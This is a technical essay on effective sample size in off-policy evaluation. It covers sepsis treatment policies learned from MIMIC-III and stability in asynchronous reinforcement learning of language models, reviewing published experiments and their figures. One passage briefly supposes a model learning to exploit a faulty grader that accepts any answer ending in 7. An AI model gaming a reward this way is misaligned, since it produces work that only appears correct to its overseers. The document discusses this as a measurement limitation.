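Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied two of its treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. They used the records of 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays. They divided each stay into as many as 20 four-hour steps and each treatment into five dose levels, which gives 25 combinations per step. They defined the state by sorting patients' measurements into 750 clusters. The reward was +100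 for survival and −100 for death, discounted for each step before the outcome.

They compared a policy learned by reinforcement learning with the doctors' own policy, random treatment, and never giving either treatment. Of the 3,855 patients held back for testing, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment in each state left only 167 with a non-zero weight.

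Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes. The usual formula gives the same number or a lower one, because it also falls when the non-zero weights are unequal. Their paper gives no count for random treatment or for never treating. Counting non-zero weights would be useless for random treatment, because that policy gives every combination a 4% chance, so every patient keeps some weight, however small.

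The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because every further decision is another chance for the treatment to differ from what the new policy would choose. In principle the weights correct for this by counting the few matching long stays very heavily, but a group of 25 patients may not include any long stays.

The ranking of the policies depended on the estimator. The weighted doubly robust estimator, which uses self-normalised weights to correct a model's predictions, favoured the learned policy. Weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model, showed no clear advantage for the learned policy and made never treating anyone appear best. This happened because only patients who received neither treatment kept any weight under the never-treat policy, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

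The doubly robust result was suspect too, because it relies on the model's estimates, which were too high. The model alone valued the learned policy at about 70 points, but a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50 at the usual length of stay. Estimators that did not self-normalise were worse, and missed the possible range of scores by many orders of magnitude.

An ESS of at most 25 was a good reason to distrust both rankings, but it did not point to these particular errors. ESS also cannot show whether the state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. In a version with 100 clusters, Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering from different random starting points, and the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. They recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do, and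 policies that give several treatments some probability, since both raise the ESS.

### An ESS rule for accepting a new policy

Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions*, built an ESS threshold into a procedure for deciding whether to replace an old policy. Their records contain only one decision each, but the action is a number, such as a bid in an advertising auction or the dose of a drug. A deterministic policy would almost never match a recorded number exactly, so their policies spread their choices over a range. The procedure has four steps:

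1. Split the records into training, validation and test sets.
2. Fit the new policy to the training set and tune its settings on the validation set.
3. Compute the ESS fraction on the validation set. If it is 1% or less, treat the estimate as invalid and keep the old policy.
4. Otherwise, compute the self-normalised estimate on the test set, and accept the new policy only if it is significantly better than the old one at the 95% level.

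The 1% limit comes from a textbook by the statistician Art Owen. With 3,855 patients, that limit is an effective sample size of about 39, and the learned sepsis policy would have fallen below it.

Zenati and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulation, where they could compute each policy's true value. They made 2,000 policies by adding random noise to the old policy's parameters and another 2,000 by adding noise to the best possible policy's parameters.

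| Policies close to | Estimate | Correct decisions | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old policy | Direct | 1,957 | 19 | 24 |
| The old policy | Self-normalised | 1,990 | 0 | 10 |
| The best policy | Direct | 1,933 | 0 | 67 |
| The best policy | Self-normalised | 1,993 | 6 | 1 |

With self-normalised estimates, more than 99% of the decisions were right in both groups. But the conditions were favourable. Each record had one decision, the old policy's probabilities were known exactly, and the candidates came from random noise, whereas a real candidate usually comes from an optimiser that has searched for a high estimate.

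The table does not separate the effect of the ESS rule from that of the significance test, so Zenati and colleagues also varied the threshold. The rule seldom mattered for policies close to the old one. For policies further away, the significance test alone accepted too many bad policies, and a suitable ESS threshold improved the decisions. A threshold that was too high also rejected good policies. The rule also helped them choose settings on a small dataset of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, where they discarded any validation split that failed the rule.

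Step 3 would work better with a minimum ESS than with a minimum fraction of the records, though, because the precision of an estimate depends on the ESS itself. With 1,000 records, a policy just above the 1% limit passes with an ESS of only about 10.

### How an optimiser exploits the weights

An optimiser that looks for the policy with the highest estimate can raise that estimate by manipulating the weights. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, named this problem propensity overfitting. (A propensity is the probability with which the old policy chose the recorded action.)

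Suppose doctors tossed a coin between two treatments for each of four patients. With either treatment, the same two patients would survive and the other two would die, so every policy has a true survival rate of 50%. A patient's weight is 2 if the new policy chooses the recorded treatment and 0 if it chooses the other.

| New policy | Weights (survivors, then deaths) | Direct estimate of survival | Self-normalised estimate |
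|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded treatment for everyone | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Other treatment for everyone | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | none (0/0) |
| Recorded treatment for survivors, other treatment for those who died | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 100% | 100% |

The direct estimate is wrong in every row. It is too high in the first because the weights for the four patients add up to 8 instead of 4. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) describes this failure as maximising the sum of the weights when all rewards are positive. If the hospital tried to minimise deaths instead, the second policy would have an estimated death rate of zero, because it avoids every action in the records. An arbitrary choice of scale therefore changes which policy the optimiser selects.

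Dividing by the sum of the weights fixes this. The first policy then has the correct estimate, the second has no estimate, and adding a constant to every score no longer changes the ranking. Swaminathan and Joachims found that a learning method based on the self-normalised estimate consistently beat the conventional one on several classification tasks.

The third policy's estimate is still 100%. It matches the survivors' records and avoids the others, so the estimate describes only patients who were going to survive. Its weights average exactly 1, and its ESS is 2 out of 4. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the ESS would be 500, and the policy would easily pass the 1% rule. A flexible policy can fit real records this way without knowing in advance who will die, because dozens of measurements per patient let it tell nearly all the recorded patients apart and learn a different choice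 for each.

*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) favours another correction, an additive control variate, which adjusts the direct estimate by a multiple of the difference between the average weight and 1. This can reduce the variance, but for the third policy the average weight is 1, so the estimate stays at 100%.

Self-normalisation can even create an incentive to move away from the recorded data. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) considers a case where the recorded actions cover only a limited range. If a new policy moves probability to the edge of that range or beyond it, the sum of the weights falls. Because the estimate divides by that sum, it can rise even though the records contain nothing about the new actions.

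Gottesman and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their sepsis policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors nearly always treated those patients aggressively, and many still died. The records contained almost no such patients who went untreated, so the algorithm had little evidence against leaving them untreated.

### Restricting the policy to recorded actions

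Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, trace the problem to the mix of patients. A policy can choose treatments but not which patients arrive at the hospital, so the weights should average 1 within every group of similar patients as well as overall. In the example above, they average 2 among the survivors and 0 among those who died.

The problem is worse when a policy makes several decisions in a row. Liu and colleagues describe a risky operation after which half the patients recover at once, while the rest need a long series of further treatments that always ends badly. A policy can recommend the operation and then a series of treatments that no recorded patient received. Every bad outcome then has a weight of zero, so the operation appears to succeed every time.

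Holding back some records for validation may not reveal that a policy is untested on some patients. If doctors gave a treatment to one severely ill patient in 1,000, a validation set with 500 such patients has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. If the training set has none either, a policy that prefers this treatment for severely ill patients avoids being judged on them in both sets. If they make up only 5% of all patients, losing their records barely changes the ESS.

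The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to let the policy choose a treatment only if the records contain it for a patient within a distance δ of the current one. They prove that, at each decision, the weights around any recorded patient then add up to at least

1 − δ · L · (number of possible treatments),

where L limits how quickly the policy's probabilities change from one patient to a similar one. With 25 treatments, this guarantees something only if δ · L is below 0.04. In their sepsis experiments δ was between 0.4 and 1, so the policy would have to change very slowly. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

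One experiment used a simulator of brain tumours, in which a policy decides whether to give chemotherapy each month for 30 months. On a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best known policy scores 100, policies limited to eligible actions averaged 95.9. Their scores, as estimated from validation data, were 1.3 points too low on average. A method with a variance penalty but no such limit averaged 77.3, and its estimated scores were 15.7 points too high. Its results varied widely across five runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

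Liu and colleagues also studied 14,971 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They first selected only from policies with an ESS of at least 200 on the 2,994 validation patients, then repeated the selection without this rule. The estimates below are survival rates on separate test data, where 81.1% of patients survived under their doctors' care.

| Method | Estimate with the rule | Test ESS | Estimate without the rule | Test ESS |
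|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 92.3% | 437 | 87.6% | 528 |
| Minimum probability under the doctors' policy | 90.2% | 298 | 82.4% | 21 |
| Variance penalty only | 86.9% | 289 | 82.4% | 21 |
| BCQ | 25.6% | 207 | 83.3% | 9 |
| PQL | 27.0% | 218 | 96.3% | 1.3 |

BCQ and PQL learn a value for each treatment in each state. Without the rule, PQL had the highest estimate in the table, but its effective sample size (ESS) was about 1, so the estimate depended almost entirely on a single patient. Its 95% interval ran from 57% to 100%. Picking the policy with the highest estimate favours policies with a low ESS, because their estimates vary more and are more likely to be very high by luck.

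The rule removed these cases, but an acceptable ESS did not mean a good policy. BCQ and PQL passed it with estimates far below the doctors' results. When Liu and colleagues could also select versions of each policy from partway through training, the two methods had estimates of 83% and 84% at nearly the same ESS.

Some overfitting also seems to have remained despite the use of eligible actions. About 19% of the test patients died, but only 2.8% of the policy's total weight in the training data was on deaths. For the two other methods that used importance weights, the shares were 0.1% and 0.3%. Some of this could be real improvement, since a good policy should avoid treatments that lead to deaths, but nobody can tell how much without a trial.

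### Penalising variance

Another response is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the estimate and let the optimiser maximise the result. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* derives such a penalty from Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's. If no history's total reward exceeds L in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true value ≥ direct estimate − L · √((1 − δ) / (δ · ESS)),

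where δ is now the chance of failure and the ESS is the population value, n/ρ. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest lower limit, collects new histories with that policy, and starts again. It is therefore not confined to old records, and the penalty mainly controls how far it moves before it needs new ones.

The researchers varied δ on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. At δ = 0.2, where the penalty is 2L/√ESS, the ESS stayed high, but the policy changed too little to reach the best performance. As δ approached 1, the penalty almost vanished, the ESS fell, the variance of the weights rose, and performance dropped again. The best results came at δ = 0.4, where the lower limit could be wrong 40% of the time. In practice, δ was a setting to tune and gave little assurance about any one policy.

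A variance penalty does not stop a policy from avoiding bad records. Liu and colleagues estimate the variance of the self-normalised estimate v as

Σ wᵢ² · (rᵢ − v)² / (Σ wᵢ)²,

where rᵢ is the outcome of patient i. In the four-patient example, the policy that avoids the deaths has an estimate of 1, and every patient who still counts has an outcome of 1. Its estimated variance is zero, so it pays no penalty. The policy that copies every recorded treatment has an honest estimate of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.25, so the penalty makes it look even worse by comparison. A penalty based on the population ESS would treat the two alike, because both are deterministic and ρ is 2 for each.

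The penalty can still be useful alongside other restrictions. In the sepsis experiment, combining it with a restriction to eligible actions raised the estimated survival rate from 90.9% to 92.3% and the ESS from 397 to 437.

### Weighting states by how often a policy visits them

Weights for whole histories multiply together a ratio for every decision, which is why they shrink the usable data so quickly. The alternative is to weight each recorded decision separately, dividing how often the new policy would reach that state and choose that treatment by how often the old policy did. Laidlaw and colleagues compared policies this way in their traffic and insulin experiments.

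In the ten-step example with two treatments, suppose the treatments do not affect which states the patient passes through. Each decision then has a weight of 2 if it matches the new policy and zero if it does not. Half of the recorded decisions have a nonzero weight, however long the histories are, compared with only 1 in 1,024 when whole ten-step histories are weighted.

Treatments usually do affect later states, so the hospital has to estimate how often the new policy would reach each state. The number of patients who arrive in a state at one step depends on how many were in each state at the step before, what treatment they received, and where that treatment tends to lead. The records show where treatments lead, so the hospital can look for weights that satisfy this relationship.

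The main drawback of visit weights is that they assume the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future, which is known as the Markov property. Two patients with identical readings today may respond differently if one has already received fluids for two days. Whole-history weights allow for such effects, as long as the recorded state contains whatever guided the doctors' choices. Visit weights also add their own estimation errors, and an ESS computed from them can be too high because decisions about the same patient are not independent, and a 20-step stay gives 20 decisions but only one outcome.

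The tumour simulator suggests how much the Markov assumption can matter. BCQ and PQL do not use visit weights, but they also rely on this assumption. When the recorded state was complete, they scored 82.7 and 100.0, compared with 89.5 for the eligible-actions method. When the state left out some of the factors that drive tumour growth, their scores fell to 13.6 and 19.6, while the eligible-actions method, which used whole-history weights, scored 95.9. Selecting from earlier versions of the policies raised the BCQ and PQL scores to 57.8 and 74.8.

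## Do they predict the collapse of reinforcement learning on stale samples?

The ESS fell before training collapsed in several published runs. These are individual examples, however, and the studies do not report how often the ESS fell without a collapse. Training can also collapse when the ESS fraction is close to 100%.

### Why the samples are stale

In reinforcement learning of a language model, a sampler generates answers to a batch of prompts, and a learner then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In synchronous training, the learner waits until the whole batch is finished, so a few very long answers can leave most of the hardware idle. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps generating answers with older parameters while the learner trains on finished ones. The finished answers are stale because they come from a version of the model several updates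 behind the learner's.

The sampler now supplies the training distribution, and the learner supplies the search distribution. The learner multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by that answer's importance weight.

Huang and colleagues use the scheme of PipelineRL, an asynchronous system that limits the lag between sampler and learner. PipelineRL also replaces the sampler's parameters while it is still generating answers, so a single answer can contain tokens from several versions of the model. The old probability of each token then has to come from the version that generated it.

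As with reward models, a high ESS is no evidence that the reward is correct. If a faulty grader accepts every answer that ends in 7, a model can learn to exploit that fault from fresh answers while the ESS fraction stays at 100%.

### Staleness and numerical differences

As noted earlier, the generating and training programs can compute different probabilities even with the same parameters. Li and colleagues separate this numerical discrepancy from staleness by running the learner's program with the sampler's old parameters. Let s be the probability that the sampler recorded, and let p_old and p_new be the learner's probabilities with the old and new parameters. Then

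ln(p_new / s) = ln(p_new / p_old) + ln(p_old / s).

The first term on the right is staleness, and the second is the numerical discrepancy.

In experiments with small Qwen3 models, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout training when the sampler used 8-bit numbers to save memory. With ordinary 16-bit numbers it was below 0.001, but staleness grew about a hundredfold when the sampler kept its original parameters. A constant shortfall in the ESS therefore suggests a difference between the programs, while a growing one suggests staleness. Separating the two requires an extra pass through the model, which took 54 seconds in a training step that otherwise took 59, although about 19 of the 54 seconds were avoidable.

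The calculation also fails if it uses the wrong old probabilities. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes training runs in which the software recomputed the old probabilities with the learner's current parameters, so the numerator and denominator were the same and every ratio was 1. An ESS computed from those ratios would have been 100% throughout, even though the KL divergence measured on the sampler's tokens reached 7 to 9 nats per token and accuracy on GSM8K fell from a peak of 73–74% to below 30%.

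### Ten updates behind

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics, using answers up to ten updates old. They truncated whole-answer importance weights at 8, which had delayed collapse longer than the other truncation and masking methods they tried. The ESS fraction declined and then dropped sharply. The KL divergence between sampler and learner shot up, and accuracy on 500 held-out problems fell abruptly.

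A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same order of events on GSM8K with a maximum lag of 12. Huang and colleagues deliberately ran that experiment on older hardware, where the mismatch between sampler and learner is larger and training can collapse even with fresh answers. Staleness may therefore not be the only cause of the collapse.

They attribute the pattern to noise in the updates, which vary more from batch to batch as the ESS falls. They write that falling ESS "reliably" predicts collapse, but their evidence is plots of individual runs. They do not give a threshold, a typical warning time or a false-alarm rate.

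It is also not surprising that the ESS moved before the KL divergence, because a few very large weights can sharply lower the ESS while hardly changing the KL divergence, as the earlier examples of rare answers showed. We would see the same order whether or not noisy updates caused the later rise in KL.

Their remedy, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), adjusts the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. A common rule for the type of optimiser they use is to make the learning rate proportional to the square root of the batch size, because larger batches give less noisy updates. VCPO replaces the batch size with the ESS:

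learning rate = usual rate × √(current ESS fraction / ESS fraction with fresh answers).

VCPO halves the learning rate if the effective sample size (ESS) fraction is 100% with fresh answers and 25% now. The update uses truncated weights, but VCPO computes the ESS from the untruncated ones, so truncation does not hide the drift. With fresh answers, the fraction was 100% in the mathematics runs but only 55% in a task where the model made several calls to outside tools, so an alarm set at 50% would have been close to going off in that task before any answers were stale.

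The rule slows training but never stops it, because the ESS of a batch cannot be less than 1. With 512 answers in a batch and a baseline of 100%, the learning rate cannot fall below 4.4% of its usual value.

VCPO also subtracts a constant b from every reward, chosen to make the update less variable:

b = Σ wᵢ² · ‖gᵢ‖² · Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² · ‖gᵢ‖².

Here Rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and ‖gᵢ‖ is the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly the answer would move the parameters before weighting. Answers with large weights and large gradients add the most noise, so they influence b the most.

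| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems, with tools) | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

On MATH-500, VCPO used 31% less computing time, and its accuracy was lower by the equivalent of two problems in 500. The saving on AIME looks larger partly because the asynchronous run lasted 220 updates and the synchronous run lasted 300. Per update, the saving was 45%. In another test, the 7-billion-parameter model trained stably with a maximum lag of 128 updates.

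### Resynchronising at one half

Li and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which the sampler kept its original parameters for all 40 updates of a run. They trained small models on Countdown and measured each one's deviation as its KL divergence from a synchronously trained model, divided by the typical KL divergence between two independent synchronous runs. A deviation of 1 is the noise floor, where the stale run is no further from a synchronous run than another synchronous run would typically be.

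The run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model used token weights truncated at 2. Its ESS fraction per token fell below one half at update 11. If the log weights had followed a normal distribution, this would have happened three updates later. At update 11 the average log weight over the sampler's tokens was −0.15, for which the normal formula predicts an ESS fraction of 74%. The actual fraction was lower because a few tokens had very large ratios.

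The deviation was 1.4 at update 10, 24 at update 20 and 152 at update 30. Li and colleagues place the departure from the noise floor at update 11, when the ESS fraction crossed one half. But they saved this model only every five updates, so their measurements can only place it between updates 10 and 15.

They then made one half a rule. Whenever the ESS fraction falls below it, the system copies the learner's parameters to the sampler, which removes all the staleness at once. These are averages over three runs with the same model:

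| Method | Deviation at update 40 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 1.0 | 57.6% |
| Importance weights, no resynchronisation | 115 | 0.5% |
| Importance weights, resynchronised at one half | 2.6 | 36.6% |
| Discrepancy-lag correction, resynchronised at one half | 0.6 | 51.9% |

Their full method, the discrepancy-lag correction, ignores tokens whose staleness ratio has moved too far and subtracts the average effect of the numerical discrepancy. It needed only one resynchronisation per run, at updates 20, 35 and 36. Without resynchronisation, two of its three runs ended below the 33.4% accuracy the model had before training.

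One of the three runs with importance weights and resynchronisation collapsed even though its ESS fraction was kept near or above one half, which is why the average accuracy of the three is so low. The ESS can also miss changes in the learner when the sampler is very stale. In the two collapsed runs of the full method without resynchronisation, about 90% of the KL divergence between the learner's answers and the original model came from tokens to which the original model gave a probability below one in a thousand. A sampler with the original parameters rarely writes such tokens, so its answers show little of the change.

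The rule also made little difference for a larger model with 8 billion parameters. In one run per method, importance weights reached 51.0% without resynchronisation and 50.4% with it. Li and colleagues also tried a more ordinary kind of asynchrony, in which the sampler of the 1.7-billion-parameter model received new parameters after every update and lagged by at most four. Importance weights alone then reached 52.9%, the full method 55.9%, and synchronous training 56.8%. A variant that rewrote any answer with an ESS fraction below one half changed only 68 of about 20,000 answers and reached 55.3%.

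They used a threshold of one half in every experiment, so the results do not show that it works better than 0.3 or 0.7. They estimate that a fixed schedule would have to resynchronise the run with importance weights every 11 updates, but they did not compare the rule with such a schedule. The threshold applies only to token weights. The whole-answer fractions in VCPO fall much faster and need a different threshold.

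### Limits on squared weights and on age

The M2PO method limits the spread of the ratios directly, by dropping tokens from the update until a measure based on the second moment of the remaining ratios falls below a limit. Huang et al. and Li et al. both tested it with a limit of 0.04. The average squared ratio is at least 1 when the ratios average 1, so this limit must apply to something else, perhaps the variance of the ratios or the average squared log-ratio. Either would put the ESS fraction of the remaining tokens at about 96%, far above one half.

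M2PO still collapsed in tests by Huang and colleagues. With a lag of up to 12 updates, the share of tokens it kept became erratic and sometimes fell almost to zero. They caution that M2PO's developers seem to have trained on answers of one fixed age, while their own system mixed answers of different ages. In tests by Li and colleagues, M2PO ended at zero accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model, and at 23.8% with the smaller model and a lag of up to four. Like truncation, dropping tokens can produce a high ESS fraction, because the fraction is computed on the remaining tokens even when few are left.

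In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) lower the priority of answers stored for reuse as they age. They multiply each answer's priority by exp(−age/τ), where age is the number of updates since the model wrote the answer and τ is a tuned constant. They derive this factor from the rule that the ESS fraction cannot exceed exp(−KL), assuming that the KL divergence grows by the same amount with every update.

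That assumption may not hold. Li and colleagues found that, early in training, the average log-ratio grew with the square of the distance the parameters had moved. If the learner moves steadily in one direction, an answer twice as old then has four times the KL divergence. Ma and colleagues nevertheless report that reusing answers with the age factor gave large gains over training on fresh answers alone in several tasks, while reusing them without it consistently made results worse. This supports favouring recent answers, but the age factor does not use a measured ESS, so the gains are only weak evidence about the ESS itself.

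### A fault in the answer queue

Pan's study also shows how a falling ESS can suggest the wrong explanation. It compares truncated importance weights with a method that does not use the sampler's probabilities. In a small training program with answers up to 32 updates old, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with importance weights ended with almost zero reward in all four main runs. The ESS fell, many token weights approached zero, and the gradients then grew sharply. This looked like the mechanism that Huang and colleagues describe.

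Pan traced the collapse to the queue that held the stored answers. While the queue was filling, it returned the first batch every time, so the first 33 updates all used the same 48 answers. Pan changed the queue to supply a new batch for every update, without changing the ages of the answers. Both new runs with importance weights learned steadily and reached 68.4% and 67.2% accuracy on held-out problems. The age of the answers was therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

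The fall in ESS may still have been part of the cause. Training 33 times on the same 48 answers could have moved the learner far from the sampler and made the weights very uneven, and the uneven weights could then have caused the collapse. The method without importance weights learned well even with the faulty queue, which fits this account. Pan does not report the ESS after the queue was repaired, so it is unknown whether it fell just as far without causing harm.

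### Weighting and clipping

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* that importance weights are not essential for stable training. Widely used methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) apply the ratio of new to old probability in two ways. The weight correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by this ratio. Clipping uses the ratio to identify and ignore tokens whose probability has already moved too far in the direction the reward favours.

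Zhang and colleagues removed the weight correction and clipping separately while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, with two updates per batch of answers. Removing the weight correction made almost no difference, but removing clipping made training unstable. Three related methods also worked without the weight correction. In one of them, Dr. GRPO, removing clipping did no harm either, with a final reward of 0.73 without it and 0.74 with it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates.

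In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made only one update with each fresh batch, so the sampler and learner had the same parameters, every ratio was 1 and nothing was clipped. Training still eventually collapsed. The ESS fraction must have been 100% apart from the effect of numerical differences between the two programs. That effect was probably small, since Huang and colleagues measured 100% for fresh answers to the same kind of puzzle. Training can therefore collapse without a fall in the ESS. It became stable when Zhang and colleagues ignored answers to which the model already gave a high probability, averaging above about 86% per token.

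Their case against the weight correction covers only mildly stale answers. They tested up to 16 updates per batch and expect the correction to matter more beyond that. Pan's other experiments, which used verl, made the answers much staler by refreshing the sampler only every 96 updates. Three runs without the weight correction ended with accuracies between 10% and 28%, while three with truncated weights ended between 76% and 79%. Clipping was inactive in both groups, so the difference came from the weights.

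Clipping is also unnecessary if something else limits the updates. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, replace it with a penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model. Their method had higher average accuracy than GRPO in all seven comparisons with stale or reused answers, by up to 2.58 percentage points. Token weights worked better than whole-answer weights or no weights. Importance weights can evidently help, but these experiments do not show whether the ESS would have predicted when training was about to fail.

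### Does a falling ESS cause the collapse?

A low ESS could cause collapse by making updates noisy. Or the learner may have moved too far from its sampler, which could both lower the ESS and cause collapse in some other way.

Li and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which stale answers bias the update, the biased update moves the learner further from the sampler, and the next update is more biased still. In their simplified model, the movement caused by this bias can grow by a constant factor with each update. If it grew by 10% each time, it would be 2.6 times as large after 10 updates and 45 times as large after 40. Resynchronising the sampler resets this movement to zero. Importance weights limit the feedback at first, but once the ratios spread out, truncating them removes much of the correction and the bias returns.

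Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise, while Li and colleagues attribute it to bias. The ESS of the untruncated weights cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because it would be low under both, and the learner's update uses truncated weights. Suppose 511 answers have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 10,000. The ESS is about 1. After truncation at 8, it is about 362, so the update may not be especially noisy. But truncation has also cut the last answer's weight from 10,000 to 8, which biases the update.

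Lowering the learning rate also helps in both accounts. It makes a noisy update less harmful, and it keeps the learner closer to the sampler, which raises the ESS. Suppose the log weights are normal, the learner moves steadily in one direction and the ESS fraction is 25%. Halving the learning rate halves the distance the learner moves during the lag, so the variance of the log weights falls to a quarter of its previous value and the ESS fraction rises to 71%. A high ESS under VCPO is therefore partly a result of the smaller steps.

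Huang and colleagues also made training more stable by fixing the learning rate at a tenth of its usual value. The ESS was similar to that under VCPO, but the model learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy. The ESS evidently cannot show whether a stable run is learning well. It is also unclear how much VCPO gains from adjusting the learning rate to the ESS, because Huang and colleagues did not test the same reductions at times unrelated to the ESS.

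Evidence from resynchronisation has the same problem. Resynchronising makes the importance weights equal and removes the staleness at the same time, so we cannot tell from its success which of the two changes mattered.

VCPO subtracts a constant from the rewards, and this comes closest to testing the noise explanation. With exact importance weights, subtracting a fixed constant makes the update less variable without changing its average. Huang and colleagues found that this step alone improved stability and accuracy with answers up to ten updates old, which suggests that noise contributes to collapse. However, they used truncated weights, for which subtracting a constant also changes the average update, so part of the benefit could have come from a change in bias.
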